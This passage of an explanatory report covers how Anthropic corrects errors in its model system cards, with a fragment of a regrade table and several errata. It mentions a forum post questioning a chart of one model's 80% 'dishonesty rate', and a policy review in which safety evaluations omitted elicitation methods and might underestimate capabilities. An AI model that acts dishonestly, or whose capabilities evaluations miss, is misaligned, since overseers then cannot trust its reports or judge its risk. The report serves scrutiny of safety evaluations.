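| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | Marked nine passes as wrong |
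| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | Reran 11 questions, of which five were still correct |

Each entry gives the old score, the new score, the date and the cause. The reruns show that a simple regrade can overcorrect. Marking all 11 suspect answers as wrong would have lowered Opus's score with several agents by about 0.9 points, but the rerun lowered it by only 0.24.

All five corrections concern general tests of search and knowledge, and neither card's list of changes includes a new safety conclusion. The corrections are good examples of how to publish an erratum, but they don't show what a company would do if a corrected score put a model over a danger threshold.

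Later lists contain mostly minor edits. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a token limit in its Claude Opus 4.8 card, *System Card* (2026). In its Fable 5 card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it corrected the reasoning setting reported as the model's best on one test.

Outside readers can also find possible errors. The forum post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* questions a chart in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which shows the model with the highest "dishonesty rate", 80%. The writer asks Anthropic to investigate because safety researchers and investors may rely on such findings, but worries that criticism could lead the company to publish less.

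Anthropic's 2024 review of its own policy contains the clearest admission of a fault that could have made a model look too safe. Some of the company's safety evaluations had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities to be low and began tracking such gaps, but it did not include corrected scores in the review.
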